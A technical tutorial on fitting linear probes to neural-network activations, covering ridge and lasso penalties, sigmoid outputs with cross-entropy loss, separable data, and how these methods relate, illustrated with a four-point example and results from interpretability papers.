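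Hastie gets the same weights by adding one made-up example per dimension, at a distance √λ along that axis and with a centred concept value of 0, and then running OLS. Here the extra points are (2, 0) and (0, 2). They raise the diagonal of ZᵀZ to 20 and 5 and leave Zᵀc at (2.8, 0.2), so the weights are 0.14 and 0.04. The extra points spread the data out in every direction, which matters most where the data were narrow.

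Shrinking the weights makes them less sensitive to noise but also biases them towards zero. With λ = 4 and the earlier noise estimate of σ = 0.1, ridge reduces the standard error of the second weight from 0.1 to 0.02, but the ridge estimate is on average only a fifth of the true weight. Judged by squared bias plus variance, ridge is more accurate than OLS if the true second weight is smaller than about 0.12 in absolute value, and less accurate if it is larger.

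In terms of variances, Emneby and colleagues write the ridge weight on a principal direction as

w_v = cov(v, c) / (var(v) + λ/N)

The denominator can't fall below λ/N, so a tiny variance can no longer turn a chance covariance into a large weight. The preferred ridge probe for birth year in Llama-2-7B used λ = 10,000 with 8,000 prompts, so λ/N was 1.25. The variance along the OLS probe's direction was 0.021. On a principal direction with that variance, ridge makes the weight about 60 times smaller than OLS does. The variance along the ridge probe's direction was 3.83.

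One could instead discard the low-variance directions and run OLS on the rest. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried this, keeping only the k directions with the most variance. As k grew, the predictions' rank order became accurate well before their values did. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as a sign that place and time are among the top dozen or so directions. Ridge has no such cut-off, since its factor falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the variance decreases.

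Both methods lose accuracy when low-variance directions help predict the concept. That is why OLS beat ridge on held-out data in Emneby and colleagues' small transformer. Ridge's squared error was still only about 0.005, for probabilities between 0 and 1.

### From least squares to the difference in means

As λ approaches zero, the ridge weights approach the OLS weights if there are more examples than dimensions and no direction is missing from the data. They approach the minimum-norm solution if there are more dimensions than examples. Directions with s = 0 get zero weight at every positive λ, and along the other directions the factor approaches 1.

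At the other extreme, when λ is much larger than every s², ZᵀZ + λI is close to λI, so w is close to Zᵀc/λ. As λ grows, the weights approach zero and their direction approaches that of Zᵀc, the covariances of the coordinates with the concept. The table shows this for the four-point example.

| λ | First weight | Second weight | Angle from first axis | R² on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.2 | 49° | 0.98 |
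| 4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 16° | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 5° | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0002 | 4° | 0.03 |

At λ = 1,000 the probe has almost exactly the same direction as Zᵀc = (2.8, 0.2), but all its predictions are close to 0.5, the mean concept value. A probe like this can still rank examples well, but it needs rescaling to predict actual values, for example by regressing the concept values on its output.

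With a very large λ, ridge gives no weight to a direction that has no covariance with the concept, however much the activations vary along it. Among directions related to the concept, variance does affect the weight. If two principal directions are equally correlated with the concept and one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, OLS gives the low-variance direction ten times the weight of the high-variance one. Ridge in the large-λ limit does the reverse.

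For binary labels, Zᵀc is a positive multiple of δ, the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, so a very large penalty gives the difference in means. The intermediate cases have a simple form too. Adding λI to the normal equations in the earlier proof about Fisher's discriminant, and following the same steps, gives

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹δ

where S is the within-class scatter. Ridge on 0/1 labels therefore runs from Fisher's discriminant at λ = 0 to the difference in means as λ grows. Unlike the original result, this also holds when there are more dimensions than examples, because S + λI always has an inverse.

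Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) show how much these estimators can differ in *From Hope to Safety*. They added artefacts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs or extra brightness on X-rays of hands, and recorded how each artefact changed an image classifier's activations. The direction of Zᵀc had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change. Directions from ridge, lasso, logistic regression and a support vector machine (another linear classifier) all had similarities below 0.6.

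This test suits Zᵀc very well because the "true" direction is itself an average difference in activations. Ridge would have reached the same score with a large enough penalty, so its result reflects the λ used more than ridge in general.

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the 256-dimensional activations of a model that generates molecules, then moved along the probe directions to change the molecules' properties. They chose OLS over ridge because a penalty may rotate the weights away from the least-squares solution, as it does by 33° in the four-point example at λ = 4. But the least-squares direction is a poor reference point when much of it comes from low-variance noise.

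Elabid and colleagues also report that ridge raised the mean R² over 14 properties from 0.707 to 0.741. The gain probably came from some other difference between the two sets of probes, not from the penalty. OLS has the highest possible R² on its training data, and with 256 dimensions and about 635,000 training molecules, its held-out R² should be almost as high.

### Ridge as a Gaussian prior

Ridge can also be derived from an assumption about the weights. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we expect each weight to be drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the labels contain normal noise with variance σ². Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of w is

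‖Zw − c‖²/(2σ²) + ‖w‖²/(2τ²)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with

λ = σ²/τ²

The ridge solution is therefore both the most probable set of weights and their posterior mean. The penalty λ should be larger when the labels are noisier or the prior favours small weights more strongly.

This helps us judge a particular value of λ. In the four-point example σ² is about 0.01, so λ = 4 corresponds to τ² = 0.0025, which means we would expect weights of about 0.05. If we expected weights of about 0.2, λ would be 0.25, and the fitted weights would be 0.172 and 0.16, much closer to OLS. Researchers usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out data.

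The ridge prior has the same variance in every direction of activation space, but a weight of a given size affects the predictions more in directions where the activations vary more. Using ridge therefore means assuming that most of what the probe can predict comes from high-variance directions. That seems to be true of place and time in Llama-2. It was also mostly true in Emneby and colleagues' small transformer, where the low-variance directions only reduced an error that was already small.

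### The lasso and soft thresholding

The lasso replaces the squared weights with absolute values. With a factor of one half that simplifies the algebra, it minimises

½‖Zw − c‖² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Unlike ridge, the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. Tibshirani introduced it in 1996, and McGrath and colleagues used it to probe AlphaZero for continuous chess concepts.

To see why, take uncorrelated coordinates, so that each weight can be found separately. Let aᵢ be the i-th entry of Zᵀc and sᵢ² the i-th diagonal entry of ZᵀZ. For a positive weight, the derivative of the objective is sᵢ²wᵢ − aᵢ + λ, which is zero at wᵢ = (aᵢ − λ)/sᵢ². If aᵢ is smaller than λ, this value is negative, which contradicts the assumption that the weight is positive. Negative weights work the same way, so the full solution is

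wᵢ = sign(aᵢ) · max(|aᵢ| − λ, 0) / sᵢ²

This operation is called soft thresholding. It moves every aᵢ towards zero by λ and stops at zero.

In the four-point example, a is (2.8, 0.2). With λ = 0.4, the first weight is (2.8 − 0.4)/16 = 0.15. The second is 0 because 0.2 is less than λ. The probe is 0.15z₁ + 0.5, and its R² on the training data is 0.89, about the same as for ridge with λ = 4.

Ridge gives no exact zeros because the slope of wᵢ² is zero at wᵢ = 0. Moving a weight slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, so any covariance with the concept, however small, leads to a non-zero weight. With lasso, the slope of |wᵢ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so moving a weight away from zero adds λ to the penalty per unit of weight. If the fit improves by less than that, the weight stays at zero.

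There is no such formula when the coordinates are correlated, so software has to search for the solution step by step. One standard method alternates between a gradient step on the squared error and soft thresholding of every weight. Adding the absolute values of the weights to a loss function and running gradient descent does not give exact zeros, as *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) points out, because the derivative of the penalty is not uniquely defined at zero. The weights end up small but not zero, and the number of units the probe "uses" then depends on the cutoff chosen for treating a weight as zero.

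The lasso also has a Bayesian interpretation, with a Laplace distribution as the prior on the weights. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and wider tails than a normal distribution, so using it means expecting many weights near zero and a few large ones.

### When sparsity suits a concept

If only a few units carry the concept, the lasso can find them with far less data than ridge would need. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) cites a 2004 result by Ng that the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the dimension for the lasso penalty, but generally in proportion to the dimension for ridge. Going from 4,096 units to 350,000 multiplies the logarithm by about 1.5 and the dimension by about 85.

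A short list of units is also easier to study than thousands of small weights. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes the lasso penalty as useful for finding "focused" neurons that have learned one concept.

But the number of units a probe needs depends on the axes used for activation space. Rotating the axes leaves the length of w unchanged, so ridge gives the same predictions. The rotation does change the sum of the absolute weights, which lasso penalises. The weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but after a 45° rotation they become (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. A concept that lies along a single direction can therefore look sparse or spread out. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so there is no general reason to expect a concept to line up with a few of them.

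When information is spread over many units, each with its own noise, a sparse probe is less accurate than one that uses them all. Suppose each of 100 units is the sum of the concept, with variance 1, and independent noise with variance 9. A probe on one unit has an R² of 0.10. Averaging ten units reduces the noise variance to 0.9 and gives an R² of 0.53, and averaging all 100 gives 0.92. A penalty strong enough to leave ten non-zero weights would lose much of the signal.

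Correlated units cause a different problem. Suppose two units have identical activations and the best probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. Splits of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have the same lasso penalty, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Their ridge penalties are 1, 0.5 and 1, so ridge gives the even split. If the units are nearly identical, the lasso usually keeps whichever happens to fit the training sample slightly better.

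In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used a lasso penalty to look for neurons that predict whether the language model Gemma 3 4B will get a question wrong. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. For a set of biomedical questions, the probe selected eight of 348,160 neuron features. On held-out answers, it scored a random wrong answer higher than a random correct one 97% of the time.

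The choice of neurons was much less certain than the predictions. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe to resampled training data, the average overlap between two selections was between 0.45 and 0.69, measured as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means about six in common, which is far more than chance would produce but too few to treat these ten as the definitive set of hallucination neurons.

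They also ranked all neurons by their weights under a ridge penalty, and at most a quarter of the neurons that the lasso selected were near the top. This is weaker evidence than the resampling result, because ridge spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons, so its ranking should differ from the lasso's selection anyway.

Information about grammar seems to be partly concentrated in a few activation entries and partly spread across many. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They joined the activations of all layers into one vector and used the lasso to select 0.01% of the entries, about ten. They then fitted a new probe with a ridge penalty to those entries alone. Refitting helps because the lasso shrinks the weights it keeps.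 In the four-point example, the lasso reduced the first weight from 0.175 to 0.15, and OLS on the first coordinate alone restores it to 0.175.

The ten selected entries worked well on a standard test of English grammar. Randomly chosen entries also did better than chance, and the gap between them and the selected entries shrank as the number of entries grew. Many entries therefore carry information about grammar, although some carry much more than others.

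The elastic net is a compromise that adds both penalties:

λ[(1 − α) Σᵢ wᵢ² + α Σᵢ |wᵢ|]

Here α runs from 0 (ridge) to 1 (lasso). The combined penalty still sets some weights to zero, but its squared term pulls the weights of correlated units towards each other, so these units tend to stay in the probe together. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used this penalty to rank neurons by their importance for linguistic properties, since both single neurons and larger groups might matter.

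### Scale and the intercept

Penalised predictions depend on the units of each coordinate, unlike OLS predictions when there are enough examples. Multiplying the second coordinate of the four-point example by 10 divides its OLS weight by 10 and leaves the rest of the OLS fit unchanged. The smaller weight adds much less to either penalty, so ridge and the lasso shrink it less. The table gives the second weight converted back to the original units.

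| Fit | Original second coordinate | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

The lasso dropped this coordinate before and now keeps most of its weight, although the information in the activations is exactly the same.

The usual remedy is to standardise every coordinate first. *RAPTOR* does this so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of penalty. Standardising is also a modelling choice, because it changes how ridge shrinks the weights. In the four-point example, it gives both coordinates the same variance, so ridge with λ = 4 halves both weights and keeps the OLS direction. After standardisation, ridge shrinks directions unequally only if coordinates are correlated. In the original units, standardising changes the large-λ limit from the difference in means to that difference with each coordinate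 divided by its variance.

The meaning of λ also depends on how the objective is written. If the objective sums the squared errors rather than averaging them, doubling the number of examples roughly halves the effect of a given λ. Some software takes the inverse of λ instead. A value copied from another paper may therefore give a much stronger or weaker penalty than intended.

Neither penalty normally includes the intercept b, because b sets the average prediction and there is no reason to expect that average to be near zero. In the four-point example, a ridge penalty on b with λ = 4 would reduce b from 0.5 to 0.25 and lower every prediction by 0.25. For years of birth, the error would be very large and would depend on whether years were counted from year 0 or from 1900. Centring the data before fitting, as for OLS, automatically leaves the intercept out of the penalty.

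## Sigmoid outputs for concepts with a bounded range

A sigmoid output rules out impossible predictions such as the 1.65 that the OLS probe in the four-point example gave for the activation (6, 0.5). The probe still computes the weighted sum x = w·z + b, known as the logit, but then converts it into a prediction p:

p = σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

### From logit to prediction

Since e^(−x) is always positive, the denominator is greater than 1 and p lies strictly between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the denominator is 2, so p = 0.5. A large positive logit makes e^(−x) tiny and brings p close to 1, while a large negative one brings p close to 0. Solving for x gives

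x = log(p/(1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 3 to 1, for example, mean p = 0.75 and a logit of about 1.1.

The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and approaches zero at both ends, so the same change in the logit has less effect near the bounds.

| Logit | Prediction | Change from one more unit of logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
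| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |

The effect of a weight on the prediction p therefore depends on p itself. A small change in coordinate i changes p by about wᵢp(1 − p) times that amount.

For a concept that runs from A to B, one rescales each label c to (c − A)/(B − A), fits the probe, and converts its output p back with A + (B − A)p. If a chess result runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, an expected result of 0.6 becomes 0.8. Rescaling does not affect R², because the errors and the spread of the labels change by the same factor.

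The bounds A and B should come from the definition of the concept. If they are the smallest and largest values in the training set, the largest value becomes exactly 1, which the sigmoid never reaches, and a new input may have an even larger value. For a concept with no natural maximum, such as a city's population, a sigmoid would impose an artificial limit.

### Why the sigmoid has to be part of the fit

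Applying a sigmoid to the output of a fitted OLS probe achieves very little. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so it keeps all inputs in the same order and leaves AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, unchanged. A cut-off on p is equivalent to a cut-off on the logit, so the boundary between two classes stays flat. The predicted values get worse. In the four-point example, the OLS predictions run from 0.05 to 0.95, and a sigmoid would squeeze them to between 0.51 and 0.72.

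Including the sigmoid in the fit changes which weights are best. Suppose we add the activation (6, 0.5) to the training data, with a concept value of 1. The OLS prediction of 1.65 is wrong by 0.65, even though it correctly puts this input at the top of the range. Refitting reduces that error by lowering the first weight from 0.175 to 0.11, but it also moves the prediction for (2, 0.5) from 0.95 to 0.73, further from the true value of 1.0.

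A logistic probe, which has a sigmoid output and minimises cross-entropy loss, avoids this. When it is fitted to the original four points, its logit is 1.011z₁ + 1.846z₂. Its predictions for them are 0.95, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.05, the same as those of OLS, which is a coincidence of this symmetrical example. For (6, 0.5), the logit is 6.99 and the prediction is 0.999. Adding that point to the training data with a concept value of 1 changes each weight by less than 1%, because the prediction is already almost 1.

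### Squared error and cross-entropy

One can fit a sigmoid output with either of two losses. For a single example they are

squared error: ½(p − c)²

cross-entropy: −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

If c = 1, cross-entropy reduces to −log p, which is 0.05 at p = 0.95 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. Squared error never exceeds 0.5.

To get the gradient with respect to the weights, multiply the derivative of the loss with respect to p by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), and by z. For squared error this gives

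(p − c) p(1 − p) z

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is (p − c)/(p(1 − p)). Its denominator cancels the slope of the sigmoid and leaves

(p − c) z

The difference between the cross-entropy and squared-error gradients matters most when the probe is confidently wrong. Suppose it predicts 0.999 for an example whose concept value is 0. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.999z. The squared-error gradient is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.001 × z, or about 0.001z, which is about a thousand times smaller. The table gives the factor multiplying z when the true value is 0.

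| Prediction | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0024 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.147 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.999 |

With a sigmoid output and squared error, an example that the probe gets completely wrong has less influence on the next training step than one it gets almost right. If training starts from poor weights, they can stay poor for a very long time.

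The small gradient is an advantage if the 0 is an annotator's mistake, because the wrong label then changes the weights much less under squared error than under cross-entropy. This favours squared error when many labels are wrong, although checking the examples with the largest errors is usually a better solution.

Squared error through a sigmoid is also not convex, so gradient descent can end in a minimum that is not the lowest. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1996) gives an example with one weight, no intercept and two training examples. The first example has an activation of 10 and a target of 0.55, and the second has an activation of 0.7 and a target of 0.25. The best weight is about 0.01, where the squared errors sum to 0.06. A second minimum lies near −1.57, where they sum to 0.30. At that weight the sigmoid's output for the first example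 is almost exactly 0 and hardly changes with the weight, so only the second example has any effect. Gradient descent from a weight of −1 would settle at this second minimum.

Auer and colleagues combined such examples to show that N examples in d dimensions can produce (N/d)^d local minima, with N/d rounded down, so ten examples in two dimensions can produce 25. They constructed these datasets for the proof and left open whether natural data can produce as many. They also proved that no local minimum is worse than the global minimum when some set of weights fits every example exactly.

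Cross-entropy avoids the problem. Its second derivative along any direction v in weight space is p(1 − p)(v·z)², which is never negative, so the loss is convex. Auer and colleagues show that every smoothly increasing output function has a "matching" loss with this property. The matching loss is cross-entropy for a sigmoid output and squared error for a linear one, so in this sense logistic regression is the counterpart of OLS for bounded outputs.

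The conditions at the minimum also have the same form as for OLS. The errors p − c must sum to zero, so the average prediction on the training data equals the average label. The errors multiplied by each coordinate of z must also sum to zero. Unlike the normal equations, these conditions have no closed-form solution, because p is not a linear function of the weights. Newton's method solves them by repeating a weighted least-squares fit until the probe's weights stop changing.

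Cross-entropy is the better default for these reasons, but McGrath and colleagues fitted sigmoid probes for binary chess concepts by minimising squared error.

### Labels between 0 and 1

The cross-entropy formula works for any label c between 0 and 1, although people usually learn it as a loss for yes/no labels. A label of 0.7 has the same effect as ten copies of the example, seven labelled 1 and three labelled 0, each with a tenth of the usual weight. The loss for that example is smallest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61 rather than zero, so a high cross-entropy on fractional labels does not necessarily mean a poor fit.

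*Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables* (Papke and Wooldridge, 1996) explains that weights fitted this way approach the true ones as the number of examples grows, provided the average concept value at each activation is a sigmoid of some weighted sum. The distribution of the labels around that average doesn't matter. The labels can be continuous, they can be proportions from groups of different sizes, and many of them can be exactly 0 or 1. A fit based on the beta distribution, a common model for fractions, is less robust because it requires the whole distribution to be right, and it gives exact zeros and ones a probability of zero.

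The standard errors need correcting because the usual formula assumes that every label is either 0 or 1. In the data that Papke and Wooldridge analysed, the usual standard errors were more than twice as large as they should have been. The correction matters little for a probe that is judged on held-out data.

Software can be a bigger problem. Papke and Wooldridge found that the statistics packages they knew either rejected fractional labels or silently converted them to 0 or 1. If the software accepts only class labels, one can enter each example with fractional label c twice, once with label 1 and weight c and once with label 0 and weight 1 − c. This gives exactly the same loss as the fractional label.

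### Linear outputs, clipping and other alternatives

A plain linear output is often good enough. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses ridge regression with no sigmoid to predict places and times, following Gurney and Tegmark's study of Llama-2. Latitude is bounded, but few cities are near the poles. On a scale from 0 at the South Pole to 1 at the North Pole, Cape Town is at 0.31 and Helsinki at 0.83. The sigmoid is fairly straight over that range, so adding one would make little difference. Ridge regression also has the advantage of an exact solution.

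The linear output does worse than the sigmoid when many values are at or near a bound. Papke and Wooldridge compared the two on American company pension plans, where the concept was the share of eligible employees who take part. The average was 85%, and in over 40% of plans everyone took part. The predictors included the firm's size and the match rate (how much the employer adds for each dollar an employee saves). R² was slightly higher for the sigmoid, at 0.152 compared with 0.143 for OLS.

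The two fits differed much more in the estimated effect of the match rate. In the OLS fit, an extra ten cents per dollar always raises participation by about 1.6 percentage points. In the sigmoid fit, for a firm of average size, the first ten cents raise it by 2.9 points, but another ten cents raise it by only 1.2 points once the employer already matches the full dollar. A linear probe may likewise have an R² nearly as high as a sigmoid probe's while its predictions are too high in some parts of the range and too low in others.

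Clipping replaces every prediction above 1 with 1 and every prediction below 0 with 0. It can only reduce the error, since the true value is never outside the range. But clipping happens after the fit, so the point (6, 0.5) still distorts the OLS weights. Clipping also creates ties, because predictions of 1.1 and 1.65 both become 1, so the unclipped scores are better for ranking inputs. Clipping is fine if only a few predictions fall outside the range.

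Another option is to convert the labels to logits, log(c/(1 − c)), and run OLS on those. This fails if any label is 0 or 1, because its logit is infinite. Those labels can be moved slightly inwards, but the fit then depends on an arbitrary choice of how far to move them. In the four-point example, replacing the label 1.0 with 0.99 gives a second weight of 2.28, and replacing it with 0.999 gives 3.44. Cross-entropy gives 1.85 without any adjustment. The pension data would have required adjusting about 40% of the labels.

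Even when no label is exactly 0 or 1, a fit to logits estimates the average logit rather than the average concept value. Suppose two inputs have the same activation and labels of 0.5 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.745, but their logits average 2.3, which the sigmoid converts to 0.91. Logit labels are a reasonable choice when all values are well inside the range, or when the log-odds themselves are of interest. The fit then has an exact solution, like any other OLS or ridge fit.

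The last alternative is to cut a continuous concept into two classes, for example by labelling everything above 0.5 as 1 and everything else as 0. This gives 0.51 the same label as 0.99 but a different label from 0.49. If the concept and a probe's score are jointly normal, cutting the concept at its median multiplies their correlation by about 0.80, so R² falls by 36%. Cutting makes sense if the threshold matters, as it does when the concept is whether a player is winning or losing, or if annotators can agree on yes or no but not on a degree.

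Probes trained on yes/no labels can still rank inputs by degree. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this with ten-sentence paragraphs, varying how many of the sentences were about an environmental, social or governance topic. For probes that averaged activations over tokens, the rank correlation between the score and the number of sentences on the topic ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. Part of this follows from the averaging. If a paragraph's activation is roughly the average of its sentences' activations, its linear score is roughly the average of their scores, which rises as more sentences are on the topic. The test therefore shows that the score reflects how much of a text is about a topic. It does not show whether a strongly environmental sentence scores higher than a mildly environmental one, because testing that would need graded labels.

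### Separable data and infinite weights

Yes/no labels can also leave a logistic probe with no finite solution. This happens when the data are separable, meaning that a flat boundary puts every example on the correct side. If w and b define such a boundary, doubling both keeps the boundary in place but moves every prediction closer to its label, which reduces cross-entropy. The weights can therefore grow without limit.

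In the four-point example, cutting the concept values at 0.5 gives labels of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first coordinate alone separates the classes. With a first weight of w and the other parameters at zero, the total loss is 4 log(1 + e^(−2w)). It is 0.51 at w = 1, 0.07 at w = 2 and 0.0002 at w = 5, and it keeps falling as w grows without ever reaching zero. The original fractional labels had a finite solution because, when every label is strictly between 0 and 1, an extreme prediction is always wrong and the loss eventually rises as the weights grow.

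Separable data are common in probing. When there are far more dimensions than examples, an exact least-squares fit usually exists, and *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that this fit separates the classes.

Separation can also occur when there are more examples than dimensions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that large datasets with random, balanced labels are almost always separable if d is more than half of N, and almost never if d is less (cited in Candès and Sur, 2018, *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*). For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, random labels therefore remain separable up to about 8,200 examples.

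Candès and Sur extend the result to normally distributed activations that do predict the label. Separation then occurs at lower ratios of d to N, and a stronger signal lowers the ratio further. Unequal classes also make separation more likely. If 90% of random labels are the same, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.255, so with 4,096 dimensions a finite solution requires more than about 16,000 examples. This closely matches their simulations with 4,000 examples, in which every run with a ratio below 0.24 had a finite solution and no run with a ratio above 0.28 did. Perfect training accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a concept unless there are many more examples than dimensions.

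Software still returns some weights for separable data because it has to stop at some point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under gradient descent, the length of w grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the separating boundary farthest from its nearest training examples. Examples further away don't affect this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to minimum-norm least squares. In both cases many weight vectors fit the training data and the algorithm determines which one is returned, but in the separable case only the direction is meaningful.

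This makes the predicted probabilities hard to interpret. For the examples nearest to the boundary, the logit grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of training steps, plus a constant that depends on the data and the step size. Ignoring the constant, the logit is about 7 after a thousand steps and 14 after a million, which gives predictions of 0.999 and 0.999999. The predicted odds increase a thousandfold between the two, even though the training data are the same.

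The direction also converges slowly. Its distance from the limit typically shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss shrinks like one over the number of steps, so the loss can be close to zero while the direction is still changing. Soudry and colleagues add that optimisers such as Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, can lead to a different limit from gradient descent.

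Adding a ridge penalty, λ‖w‖², to the loss solves the problem. Very large weights then always give a high loss, because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero to offset the penalty. For any positive λ, exactly one w minimises this loss, provided both classes are present. The table gives the result for the four points with labels 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| λ | First weight | Prediction for the two positive points |
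|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.53 | 0.994 |
| 0.0001 | 4.54 | 0.9999 |

The weights are now finite, but the probe's confidence depends almost entirely on λ. *RAPTOR* uses penalised logistic probes of this kind, and their penalty needs to be chosen as carefully as in ridge regression.

As λ approaches zero on separable data, the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin separator. Soudry and colleagues credit this result to Rosset and others. When λ is very large, the weights are so small that every prediction is close to the average label. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then proportional to the difference in means between the two classes, and so is w. Ridge regression gives the same direction for very large λ.

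Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, prefer a fixed upper limit on the length of w to a ridge penalty, which always shrinks the weights. The limit changes the weights only when w would otherwise exceed it. For separable data the two differ little in practice, because the limit determines the length of w just as the penalty strength λ does.

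Logistic weights can be too large even when the data are not separable. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer cite a simulation by Sur and Candès in which this happened with 4,000 examples and 800 dimensions. Sur and Candès also proved that, under certain conditions, the estimated weights approach a multiple of the true ones greater than 1. The direction can still be accurate, so the probe may classify well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A ridge penalty counteracts this overestimation. One can check the result by comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies on held-out data.

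### When OLS and logistic regression find the same direction

For some distributions of activations, OLS and logistic regression give the same direction, and the choice between them affects only the scale and the intercept. Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016), in *Scaled Least Squares Estimator for GLMs in Large-Scale Problems*, give a short proof for normally distributed activations. Take activations with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and so many examples that sampling noise is negligible. At the minimum of the cross-entropy, the average of pz equals the average of cz. For a normal distribution, a standard result called Stein's lemma turns the average of pz into kΣw, where k is the average of p(1 − p). Therefore

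w = (1/k) Σ⁻¹ avg(cz)

and Σ⁻¹ avg(cz) is the OLS solution. The logistic weights are the OLS weights divided by k. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, they are at least four times as large.

The proof makes no assumption about how the labels depend on the activations, so it holds even if a sigmoid is the wrong model. It also extends to ridge penalties. A logistic fit with penalty λ gives the same direction as OLS with penalty λ/k. If k is 0.1, the same λ regularises a logistic probe ten times as strongly as a linear one, so comparing them at equal λ is unfair.

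Erdogdu and colleagues trace the idea to Fisher in the 1930s and a general version to Brillinger in 1982. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, replaced the assumption of a normal distribution with the weaker condition that, given the true weighted sum for an input, the expected value of any other weighted sum is a linear function of it. This holds for all elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids, including ones with much heavier tails than the normal. The label must depend on the activation only through one weighted sum, but that dependence can take any form.

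Li and Duan's theorem also requires a convex loss with a proper minimum, so it doesn't cover squared error through a sigmoid, where the loss is not convex, or unpenalised logistic regression on separable data, where the loss has no minimum.

The two methods also agree if each class is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, even though the activations as a whole are then a mixture of two normal distributions. Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, show that the logistic solution is then the inverse covariance matrix times the difference in means. This is Fisher's discriminant, which OLS on 0/1 labels also recovers. For other distributions, they prove only that the logistic weights lie within 90 degrees of the difference in means if the classes overlap and no coordinate is redundant. This guarantees very little in thousands of dimensions,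 where two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

The data in the four-point example are far from normal, and the OLS weights point 49° from the first axis while the logistic weights point 61° from it, although both probes make identical predictions on the training data. The difference can be negligible with many examples and mild departures from normality. Erdogdu and colleagues show that the two sets of weights are still approximately proportional for a broad class of distributions. On a particle-physics dataset with 11 million examples and 29 predictors, rescaled OLS had a test error of 22.40% and logistic regression 22.38%.

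The evidence from language-model activations is mixed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic directions with differences in means, which match the OLS direction only if the variance within the classes is the same in every direction. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 (an angle of 37 degrees) in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

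*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. One of them is Fisher's discriminant, which gives the OLS direction. At its best layer, Fisher's discriminant reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.81 for the difference in means at theirs. The three directions were clearly different. The best layers also differed, so the five-point gap between Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression is not purely due to the loss.

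Such differences can arise because real activations need not be elliptical. They can also arise when the data are separable or nearly so, because the logistic direction then depends on the penalty and the examples closest to the boundary, while OLS uses all the examples. The angle between the two weight vectors can also exaggerate the disagreement, because much of an OLS probe's length may lie in directions where the activations hardly vary. Correlating the two probes' logits on held-out inputs is a better way to tell whether the choice of loss matters for prediction.

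## Choosing the penalty strength and what it changes

λ has to be chosen on examples held out from the fit, because training error is always lowest at λ = 0. The λ that predicts best on those examples can still give an unstable direction or overconfident probabilities.

### Validation sets and cross-validation

The simplest procedure is to fit one probe for each λ on a grid, score them all on the validation set and keep the best. The grid should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the shrinkage factor s²/(s² + λ) depends only on the ratio of λ to s². If the best value is the first or last on the grid, the grid should be extended past that end.

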